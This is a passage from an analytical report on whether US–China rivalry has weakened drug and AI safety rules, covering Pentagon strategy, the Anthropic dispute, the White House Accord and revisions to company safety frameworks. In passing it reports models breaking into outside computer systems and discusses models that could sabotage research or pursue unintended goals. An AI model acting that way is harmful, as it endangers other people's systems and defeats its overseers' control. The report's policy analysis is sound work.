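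*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) partly avoids this difficulty by using the dates of approvals. Regulators in several countries approve unusually many drugs in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays. Patients later report more serious side effects from those drugs. How hard a drug is to evaluate should have little to do with the time of year, so the likelier explanation is that reviewers were hurrying to finish pending applications.

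If a holiday can have this effect, a rushed drug approval during an international crisis is weak evidence that foreign rivalry caused the haste, because any deadline might have caused it.

### Competing with China for trials

In 2026 American health officials began to justify faster drug testing by pointing to China. According to Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026), Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said in April that companies took an average of about 380 days to go from first requesting advice to getting permission for a human trial in the United States, compared with 220 in China.

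In June the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published *Operation Trialblazer* (2026), a plan to bring early trials back to the United States. The plan cites a national security commission's warning that the country risks losing military and economic advantages to China. Several of its changes reduce what companies must do, or what they believe they must do.

| Change | What companies could omit | Is it a cut corner? |
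|---|---|---|
| Less manufacturing data before phase 1 | Proof that a drug stays stable for longer than the trial lasts | Probably not, since FDA guidance already asked for no more |
| Fewer animal tests | In some cases, tests on a second species | Possibly, depending on how well scientists understand that type of drug |
| One ethics review per trial (under consideration) | Repeat reviews of the same trial at each hospital | Probably not, since one board would still review it |
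| One main trial for final approval | A second large trial, if other evidence supports the first | Quite possibly, because a second trial can expose a lucky result |

The last change could affect the most people, because many patients may take an FDA-approved drug, while a phase 1 trial usually involves only a few dozen volunteers. It also has the weakest link to China. HHS justifies it by citing advances in biology and better data, and since 1997 American law has allowed approval based on one trial plus supporting evidence.

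Several of the other ideas are also older than the current worry about China. Congress removed the legal requirement for animal tests in 2022, and federally funded trials already use a single ethics board. The rivalry may have helped officials get these reforms adopted without being the original reason for them. Drug companies want faster approvals anyway, and in November their lobby group BIO proposed a plan to speed up drug development and counter China (Wu, 2026, *BIO unveils plan for US to remain biotech’s ‘global leader’*).

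HHS also cites Australia, a close American ally, as a competitor, noting that trials there can begin in fewer than 70 days. The department wants the investment and jobs that come with early trials, and would want them even if relations with China were excellent. This looks more like commercial competition between countries than fear of an enemy, although the security language may have made it easier to win support.

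It is too early to tell whether the changes make trials more dangerous. The FDA has started a pilot programme in which outside research institutions help companies prepare their applications and the agency reviews each part as it arrives. The first applications are due in 2027, according to BioCentury's *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (2026).

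## Have governments loosened AI safety requirements because of rivalry?

American health officials cited China in support of drug reforms they also wanted for other reasons. Since 2025, AI policy officials have cited China too, often more bluntly. Most of their decisions are public and came with written reasons, so we can compare what each government changed with the reason it gave, and then ask whether lobbying or domestic politics explains the change just as well.

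| Decision | Effect on safety requirements | Stated reason | Other likely reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| US repeal of Biden's AI order, January 2025 | Ended reporting duties | AI dominance, security and removing ideological bias | Undoing a predecessor's policies |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Recommended removing barriers | Winning a global race | Industry lobbying |
| Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | Let a board waive tests that no law requires | A military AI race | Impatience with bureaucracy |
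| US national security memorandum, June 2026 | Sped up adoption but required testing | Competitors' military AI | The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Added voluntary controls and audits | Safety | Avoiding new laws |
| EU postponement, July 2026 | Delayed duties for high-risk AI | Technical standards that were not ready | Pressure from industry |
| Chinese rules on generative AI, July 2023 | Dropped a licensing duty from the draft | Support for the industry | Competition with the United States |

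### A repeal on the first day

On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), describes Biden's order as imposing basic safety reporting requirements on AI companies. Revoking it therefore ended companies' duty to report their safety work to the government, without removing any requirement to do that work.

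Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, an online copy of part of the US Code, shows that Trump revoked the order through item (ggg), the 59th entry on a list in a longer order. The same list cancelled at least 58 other earlier decisions, so rivalry with another country isn't needed to explain this one.

Trump gave his reasons three days later in the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, competitiveness and national security. He also wanted AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order names no rival country. It required agencies to identify any actions they had taken under Biden's order that might hinder the new policy, and to suspend, revise or rescind them. If they couldn't do so immediately,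 they were to grant all available exemptions in the meantime.

Biden saw China as a rival too. In his farewell address, which Gilad Abiri quotes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, he insisted that America, not China, must lead the world in AI, and he warned that AI could create new threats without safeguards. The two presidents had the same rival but reached opposite conclusions about safety reporting, so fear of China can't fully explain the repeal.

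### The plan to win

In July 2025, the White House released an AI action plan titled "Winning the Race". The plan opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and compares this to the race to the Moon. The law firm Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) summarises the plan's focus as deregulation, permitting, procurement and export control.

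The plan loosened safety requirements less than its title suggests. It called for cutting "red tape" and removing references to climate change, misinformation and diversity from federal safety frameworks, but removing those references would not make an AI system harder to control. The plan also consists mainly of recommendations, according to the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, an account of a March 2026 debate among Harvard students.

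AI companies had lobbied for much of this. When the government asked for advice before the plan came out, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state AI laws could hurt American competitiveness and security. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Both companies would save money if states regulated them less, whatever China did. But Anthropic and OpenAI also lobbied for the government to get better at assessing powerful AI systems, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*.

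The argument that America must compete with China has not always been enough to get a proposal through Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The ban's powerful supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China, and one set of advertisements urged that "we can’t let China get the upper hand". The ban did not become law.

### "Speed wins"

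The Pentagon's AI strategy is the clearest case of a government treating safety testing as an obstacle in a race with other states. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued it on 9 January 2026 as a memorandum of the Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's new name. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". In the same paragraph, he asked his staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...".

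Under the heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers", Hegseth listed the obstacles he wanted to eliminate, including "test and evaluation and certification". He told staff to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He also wanted the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. If a military test takes longer than 30 days, the Pentagon would have to start it before the public release, drop it, or miss the target.

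The memorandum has limits as evidence. Hegseth did not define "alignment" or name a test to skip. The board can't waive tests that Congress has written into law. The strategy also governs what the Pentagon does with a model after a company has built and released it, so it doesn't directly shorten the company's own testing. Hegseth wrote of "adversaries" and an "AI arms race", but China does not appear in the published text.

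Even so, commercial competition can't explain this document as it might explain a company's decision, because the Pentagon has no customers to lose to another firm. An official with authority over the tests gave a race against foreign militaries as his reason for pushing them aside, but the evidence doesn't include a record of anyone then dropping a particular test.

The board's design is also worrying, because the under secretary for research and engineering both sets it up and receives monthly reports on how fast the main AI projects are moving. That is much like the position of the Seventh Fleet commander, who needed ships and could also excuse their expired certificates.

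### Testing returns in June

Five months later, Trump signed a broader directive for the military and intelligence agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It replaced a Biden memorandum and again called for faster adoption. Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy", and contrasted it with competitors using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". The White House's accompanying *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives more domestic reasons, saying that the old policy burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and made them dependent on single suppliers.

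But the memorandum requires a good deal of safety work. AI systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Steerability, the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, is close to alignment. Agencies had 120 days to propose standard testing methods. They must also plan an AI test range and prioritise research on reliability and control.

Under Biden, companies could voluntarily submit frontier models for testing by a civilian standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks Trump's memo brings testing inside the security agencies and makes it a condition of the contract. His co-contributor Michael Horowitz, who helped to run Pentagon policy on emerging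 technology, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change. Both consider the memo more careful than its rhetoric, though Horowitz doubts that everyone will trust this White House to carry it out. The privacy group EPIC is harsher, and in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) it accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties.

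Interstate tension is part of the reason for the testing requirements, which shows that it can also lead governments to add safety measures. An army that expects to fight a capable enemy needs software that works and that the enemy can't sabotage. The memorandum therefore offers willing companies joint exercises in which security staff attack a model to find its weaknesses, along with help in protecting it from theft. These measures cover only a narrow set of dangers, however. A model that is well guarded against Chinese spies can still pursue goals that its developers never intended.

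One clause could make military AI more or less safe, depending on how quickly the government approves changes. It requires the government to ensure that no company can disable or materially change a system that troops depend on without federal knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from unexpected changes during a mission. But if a developer finds a dangerous flaw in a model the military is already using, the flawed model stays in service until the government approves a fix, which matters little if approval takes an hour but a lot if it takes a month.

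### The dispute with Anthropic

That clause stems from a dispute with one American company, Anthropic, whose contract barred the military from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for all lawful purposes, Anthropic refused, and in February 2026 the government designated the company a supply chain risk.

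Hegseth's January strategy had set up the conflict. He wanted models free of company policies that might limit lawful military uses, and ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days. The strategy as a whole is about a race, but he made this demand in a passage headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", most of which attacks diversity programmes and ideological "tuning". Rivalry was part of the context, but the demand was more directly tied to a fight over American politics.

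The courts have so far disagreed about the government's conduct.

- In August a federal judge in California found that the designation was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported. The judge concluded that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI.
- On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it performing national security work.
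- Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree to one.

The California judge saw retaliation, and the Washington majority saw distrust of a supplier. Neither ruling was based on fear of China. A government concerned only with outpacing a foreign rival would also have had good reason to keep Claude, and Horowitz asks how the United States benefits from depriving itself of a leading AI company's talent and technology. The Pentagon did have alternatives, though, since by May it had agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks.

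Anthropic's limits governed how the military could use a model, not how carefully the company tested it. The dispute probably still affects safety, because other developers have now seen that a supplier can lose military business by insisting on such limits. The June memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. A company that wants defence work therefore has less reason to write restrictions into its contract, and that would be equally true if the United States had no foreign rival.

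### A promise without penalties

By September 2026 several developers had disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have.

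1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including its potential to help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. Companies should also ensure that models don't break into systems unintentionally.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
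4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole arrangement and receives the auditors' reports.

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. The accord allows for the measures to become law one day but creates no new regulatory requirement. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

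The vaccine makers' pledge of September 2020 was credible largely because the FDA was unlikely to accept less than they had promised. No regulator holds companies to the accord in that way. A company that skips its outside audit faces no fine, though it risks embarrassment and perhaps a tougher law later.

It is hard to say whether rivalry kept the accord voluntary. Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Days after the signing, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had also turned down calls to cooperate with Beijing. But the companies' own preferences could also explain it, since companies usually prefer a promise to a law and six of the most valuable ones took part. The accord does show that a government can compete with China and ask its own developers for more safety work in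 the same week.

### Europe and China

The European Union (EU) postponed the duties that its AI Act places on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028. When the European Commission proposed the delay in 2025, it argued mainly that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready, a reason that would apply even without rivalry between states.

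The Commission was also concerned about competition, having declared in April 2025 that Europe should become a global leader in AI and needed to be more competitive. But much of the pressure came from the United States, an ally, and its companies. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry, and OpenAI's chief executive had suggested in 2023 that the company might leave Europe if the rules proved too strict. A government that relaxes its rules to keep investment is competing commercially with other countries, and it can do so without feeling any military threat. The postponed duties also mostly concern how organisations use AI to make decisions about people, so the delay has little effect on how developers align their most capable models.

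China's leaders speak about AI much as American leaders do. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China must occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies. In April 2025 he urged officials to master advanced chips, but also told them to prepare for AI's "unprecedented risks and challenges".

China loosened one important set of rules, for services that generate text and images. The draft required companies to get a licence before launching any such service and to guarantee that its output was true. The final version, from July 2023, dropped both requirements. Reuters, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes, called the result "far less onerous" and said Beijing wanted to support the technology's development. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that this leniency may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

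That argument is about effects and doesn't establish what Chinese officials intended. They publish little about how they make rules, as Abiri acknowledges, so outsiders have to infer their motives from speeches and successive drafts. Officials might have dropped an unworkable truth requirement even without the rivalry. Chinese companies must still register their algorithms, pass security assessments and respect "core socialist values". Despite the rivalry, both governments kept the checks they cared about most, including the party's control over what people read and the Pentagon's control over its suppliers. This suggests that rivalry mainly endangers rules that a government was already willing to lose.

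### Would safety rules lose the race?

Opposing AI safety rules because of competition with China makes sense only if a lead in AI lasts, rules would slow American developers enough to threaten that lead, and the extra speed makes the United States safer overall. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* disputes all three claims.

Leads in AI have not lasted long. Abiri cites a measured performance gap between American and Chinese systems that fell from nine percent to two percent in 13 months. Arbel and Tokson explain that leads are short because knowledge about AI leaks. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that improved its answers by reasoning at length before giving them. The company kept its methods secret, but competitors could see that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of the same kind. Companies also train models on a competitor's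 output. Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

Delay matters more when the lead is short, however. If America is six months ahead, a rule that delays its developers by one month uses up a sixth of their lead, whereas the same delay would hardly matter to a country five years ahead. The better reply to concerns about delay is that a follower who learns by copying also slows down when the leader does. How much of its lead America would lose therefore depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American discoveries, and nobody has a good measure of that.

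Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in some technologies have lasted for decades, such as stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. A lead in AI might also last if a system became good enough to improve itself, since a small advantage could then compound. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, because research usually brings diminishing returns and electricity and hardware would still limit growth.

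In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates how much safety rules would slow American developers. He considers the cost of laws like California's, especially the cost of testing for catastrophic abilities. Two non-profits that run such tests, METR and Apollo Research, cost about $5 million and $15 million a year by his estimate, so he assumes testing would cost a large company $25 million. He expects training a future flagship model to cost at least $25 billion, so testing would add about 0.1% to that cost.

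People who worked at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would raise the true figure to about 1%. He adds another 1% for possible future rules, such as outside audits and technology that reveals where chips are. The United States had about ten times as much computing power as China when he wrote, so an American company could train a model ten times as large as the best Chinese one. A 2% rise in costs would reduce that to 9.8 times.

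Alexander estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years. If equal percentage increases in computing power always add the same amount of time, a 2% rise in costs takes away only three to six days.

This is a rough estimate, and its weakest part is the cost of training. Testing that costs $25 million would add 2.5% to the cost of a $1 billion training run, before counting any delay. A law that made companies wait a month before release would also delay them by far more than six days if they couldn't use the month to train the next model. Alexander accepts that he could be wrong by a factor of ten and many small rules could add up. But he thinks selling advanced chips to China would shrink the lead much more than any safety law under discussion. He also points out that some safety laws make developers guard their models better, which makes the models harder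 for China to steal.

Alexander's estimate does not cover every kind of AI law. A Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, for example, would burden the schools, hospitals and small businesses that use AI. He thinks China hopes to win in applications like these by putting slightly worse models to work more quickly. Someone could reasonably oppose that law because of competition with China and still support safety tests for the largest developers. The White House Accord makes this distinction easier to defend, since six companies have now agreed to outside audits without anyone claiming that they had lost the race to China by doing so.

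The claim that extra speed makes a country safer is the hardest to test. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that weaker rules would soon leave societies more exposed to cyberattacks and machine-made propaganda. Later they would make biological weapons easier to obtain, and eventually they would tempt governments to deploy systems that nobody can control. Arbel and Tokson add that the United States could not win the competition in any lasting sense without conquering China or destroying its ability to do AI research.

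These replies are stronger against the idea that America should win regardless of the consequences than against an official who wants a modest lead and thinks a particular rule does too little good to justify its drawbacks. Arbel and Tokson believe an American lead is worth having, and ask only that policymakers weigh it against safety as they would for drugs or cars. Their claim that companies would test more carefully without talk of a race is plausible but unproven, since American developers would still be competing with one another.

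### The case for moving fast

The best argument for fast military deployment is that waiting is also dangerous. In the Belfer Center's debate, the team defending the administration's strategy called technological inferiority the greatest risk. If an enemy's AI can plan an attack faster than American officers can respond, a carefully tested system that never reached those officers won't have saved anyone. The armoured trucks that the Pentagon rushed to Iraq saved lives despite their flaws.

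Speed can also make software safer. Hegseth wanted to put AI into soldiers' hands and gather feedback "within days not years". Jeffrey Ding's work on accidents and slow military procurement supports him on this point. A new model may also be more reliable than the one it replaces, in which case an army that takes a year to approve each version would spend that year using the more dangerous one.

The same debaters made a serious argument against Anthropic's position. They saw no reason why software companies should decide how the army uses their products when makers of rifles and artillery don't. Elected leaders and military lawyers answer for those decisions, while a chief executive answers mainly to shareholders. People who distrust the current administration may be glad a company refused it, but they might feel differently if a company vetoed a mission they supported. Nguyen wants Congress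 to write the limits on surveillance into law, so that neither the Pentagon nor its suppliers could set them alone.

This makes a good case for speed where mistakes do little harm and users can notice them. Much of the Pentagon's plan fits that description, including the project to give three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. But Hegseth's instruction about imperfect alignment also applies to a project to develop AI agents for "battle management", from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. An error there could kill people before anyone could give feedback.

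## Have AI companies reduced safety work, and is rivalry between states the reason?

The Pentagon can speed up the military's adoption of a released model, but before release the company mostly decides how much to test and which safeguards to build. It sets out some of those decisions in its safety framework. Since the start of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have rewritten their frameworks so that some precautions depend on what other developers do. The frameworks' terms for these developers, such as "competitors" or "another frontier AI developer", could mean American or Chinese companies.

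### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It required stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that the company would stop if it couldn't build the safeguards in time.

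Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer contains that promise. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund compare the two policies and find that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but weakened its promises about future ones.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that aren't ready in time | An implied promise to pause | A promise to delay only in certain situations, which depend on competitors |
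| Security against theft by hostile states | Required for more capable models | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that can do a junior researcher's job | Anthropic had to explain how it had made the risks acceptable | No separate threshold at this level |
| Current safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required, whatever competitors do |
| Public reporting | Mainly on individual models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months |

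Anthropic will have cut a corner if it trains or releases a model that its old policy would have stopped, but removing the promise doesn't in itself make any model less safe. In February the company said that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while less careful ones carry on, had not yet arisen.

The old promise was also weaker than it looked. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a "clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0, in October 2024, widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, calls that exception a relaxation of the company's commitments. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely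 to pause.

The 2026 version of Anthropic's policy changed what the company must do if it builds a dangerous model and can't tell how careful its rivals are. The old policy required the stronger safeguards unless Anthropic could show that a rival was being careless. The new one allows weaker safeguards unless Anthropic has evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. This change could often matter, because companies know little about each other's unreleased models.

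### When Anthropic would still wait

An appendix to version 3.0 describes what Anthropic will do in three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which the company defined as able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

1. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
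2. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument, it will at least match their precautions. It will delay until it can.
3. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Anthropic can drop the first commitment if it has even one close competitor, and the second if even one is careless or secretive. OpenAI or Google could meet both conditions even if there were no Chinese developers.

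Secrecy between hostile states could still greatly affect the second commitment. If Anthropic had three American competitors and one Chinese one, each with an independent 80% chance of providing the evidence Anthropic needs, the chance that all four would do so would be 41%. Removing the Chinese company would raise it only to 51%. But if hostility made Chinese laboratories so hard to inspect that the Chinese company's chance was 20%, the chance for all four would fall to 10%. Anthropic might then skip a delay because of interstate tension, even if nobody at the company felt hostile towards China.

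Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the appendix doesn't cover, which leaves the decision to the company. It also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

Other revisions are harder to classify as stricter or looser. In May Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help a capable team make a weapon far worse than covid. The new threshold requires a more capable model, one that can stand in for scarce, world-leading specialists, but the weapon need only be as bad as covid.

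Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) narrows access to fully unredacted risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. The company says this is because it is growing and some of the information is highly sensitive. Fewer employees can now check whether the public version omits something important, though 200 is still a large number of people to trust with sensitive information.

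The same version clarifies when AI has sped up AI research enough to cross a threshold. If progress would have slowed by half without AI tools, and the tools kept it steady, the threshold has not been crossed, even though progress is twice as fast as it would have been. Anthropic reasons that the threshold is meant to catch runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace is not a sign of it. This is a technical argument, and its merits do not depend on whether Anthropic has competitors.

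### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI had introduced a similar idea ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. It wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only if it first confirmed that the risks had really changed, announced the adjustment publicly, judged that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its safeguards "at a level more protective".

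The reasoning has some force, because blocking help with making a weapon in ChatGPT prevents less harm if anyone can already download a model that gives the same help. But every developer can reason this way. If five companies each relax a safeguard because doing so adds only 2% to the total risk, together they add about 10%, even though each has followed a rule against meaningful increases. Similarly, in Polborn's race model, careful players copy the most reckless one because their own restraint no longer makes anyone safer.

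The 2025 framework also contains changes that don't depend on what rivals do. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that OpenAI cut its risk levels from four to two, keeping only "High" and "Critical". The commentary concedes that the lower levels arguably did little, since OpenAI was always willing to release medium-risk models. It objects more strongly to the loss of a category for "unknown unknowns", dangers nobody has yet identified. OpenAI can add such a danger to the framework once it becomes known, but by then a model may already have caused harm.

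Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI also stopped requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy, and made them optional. This is a clear case of a company dropping a required check, but the tests have little to do with whether a model pursues goals its developers never intended. Other parts of the framework matter more for alignment.

OpenAI was also relying more on automated tests to develop products faster, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), a copy of a TechCrunch article. The company said it had not abandoned testing by people. A set of test questions that would take a team two weeks may take a computer an afternoon, with no loss of quality. But the computer may also miss a danger that an experienced tester would have noticed and followed up.

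The head of Google DeepMind appears to share the view behind these clauses. Semafor reports that he and Anthropic's chief executive had both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. Such remarks are weaker evidence than a change to a written policy.

### More disclosure, weaker promises

Anthropic now makes fewer firm promises but has agreed to disclose more. It publishes Risk Reports in which it assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. The reports also cover some models that it uses only internally, such as any that carry out large-scale research without human direction. An unreleased model could still sabotage the company's research or help to train its successors badly.

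If Anthropic justifies a risky decision largely by pointing out that other companies' models are dangerous too, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Under the old exception, it would also have had to argue for regulation to the US government. It must still describe its efforts to raise awareness and encourage regulation.

An outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge the risk. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. In February it said that its models did not yet require such a review but that it was already testing the process. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic will mostly be "grading its own homework" until a review is compulsory.

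OpenAI has also added a document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly because of new laws. OpenAI says the document explains how its practices fit California's transparency law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and that its older Preparedness Framework remains in force and sometimes goes beyond legal requirements. Some governments have therefore required companies to disclose more, even while others compete to lead in AI.

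Whether disclosure makes up for a weaker promise depends on who reads the reports and what they can do in response. A pause would cost Anthropic sales and alert everyone to the danger. A report that calls the risk unacceptable, followed by a release, would probably attract less attention, as Williams and Freund point out. They came to view the new policy more favourably, partly because they would rather a company say honestly what it will do than make a promise it won't keep. But they worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will copy the weaker promises without the reports.

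### The reasons companies gave

None of the explanations in the table names China.

| Change | Stated reason | Type of reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its implied promise to pause | Others might carry on without strong safeguards | Competitors, nationality unstated |
| | Washington has made little progress on AI safety | Weak regulation |
| | Tests can't clearly show when a model crosses a threshold | Technical |
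| Anthropic makes stronger security a recommendation | One company may be unable to achieve it alone | Technical and financial |
| OpenAI allows itself to adjust safeguards | Another developer might release a risky system | Competitors, nationality unstated |
| OpenAI automates more tests | Faster product development | Commercial |
| OpenAI publishes a governance framework | New laws in California and Europe | Regulation |

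The technical reason is worth taking seriously. Anthropic (2026) says its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue confidently that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not prove that a model would help a novice in a real laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more capable models are available by the time such a study ends. Anthropic says it used the stricter safeguards when it was unsure, but found it hard to persuade others to do the same on such evidence.

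A further reason is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that its models had not crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have forced it to adopt expensive safeguards or pause. A less demanding policy could in principle lead to more honest assessments.

The competitive reason is easier to connect to rivalry, but not to a particular country. An Anthropic executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made little sense if "competitors are blazing ahead". Ordinary business competition would be enough to produce this attitude because the benefits of caution go largely to other people, as Mengesha points out. Companies also resist precise rules because vague ones leave them free to respond to competitors.

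Anthropic's policy treats foreign governments as possible thieves, and its higher security levels are meant to stop well-resourced states from stealing a model. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes defence against the most capable attackers as "currently not possible", and says that companies will probably need help from the national security community. Interstate tension may therefore have contributed to the weaker promise. If hostile states try harder to steal models, adequate security becomes more expensive, and a company is less willing to promise it.

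Tension with China may also have contributed to Anthropic's new policy indirectly, by keeping American regulation weak. Anthropic complains of an "anti-regulatory political climate" and says that government policy has shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. Officials and lobbyists have often used China to justify that shift. Weak regulation may then have persuaded Anthropic that it couldn't rely on others to be careful. But companies also oppose regulation to save money, and politicians oppose it on principle, so it's hard to say how much of the opposition comes from fear of China.

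### Why mention China only to governments?

The companies name China much more readily when they want something from Washington. When the government asked for advice on its AI plan, Anthropic cited China's work on "powerful dual-use AI systems" in support of the effort, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Google referred more neutrally to a "global AI competition". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and in every policy proposal, by Transformer's count.

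*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of congressional hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often appealed to competition and hostility between countries. Several senators then adopted the idea that developing AI with little restraint would protect American values.

This contrast is some evidence that fear of China did not directly cause the changes to the frameworks. Anthropic says that democracies must stay ahead of China, so it had no obvious reason to hide that motive in February. Blaming China would also have been popular in Washington, and more flattering than admitting that Anthropic feared being overtaken by OpenAI. But a company writes its safety framework for a different audience, including customers and regulators in other countries, and may prefer neutral language. "Competitors" could also include Chinese companies without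 naming them.

### The case that the race is American

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge who studies the risks of frontier AI, goes further and thinks the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is mainly between American companies. He argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). He thinks that the idea that China is racing the United States for global dominance comes almost entirely from the West, and that many of its promoters would profit from looser rules or more investment.

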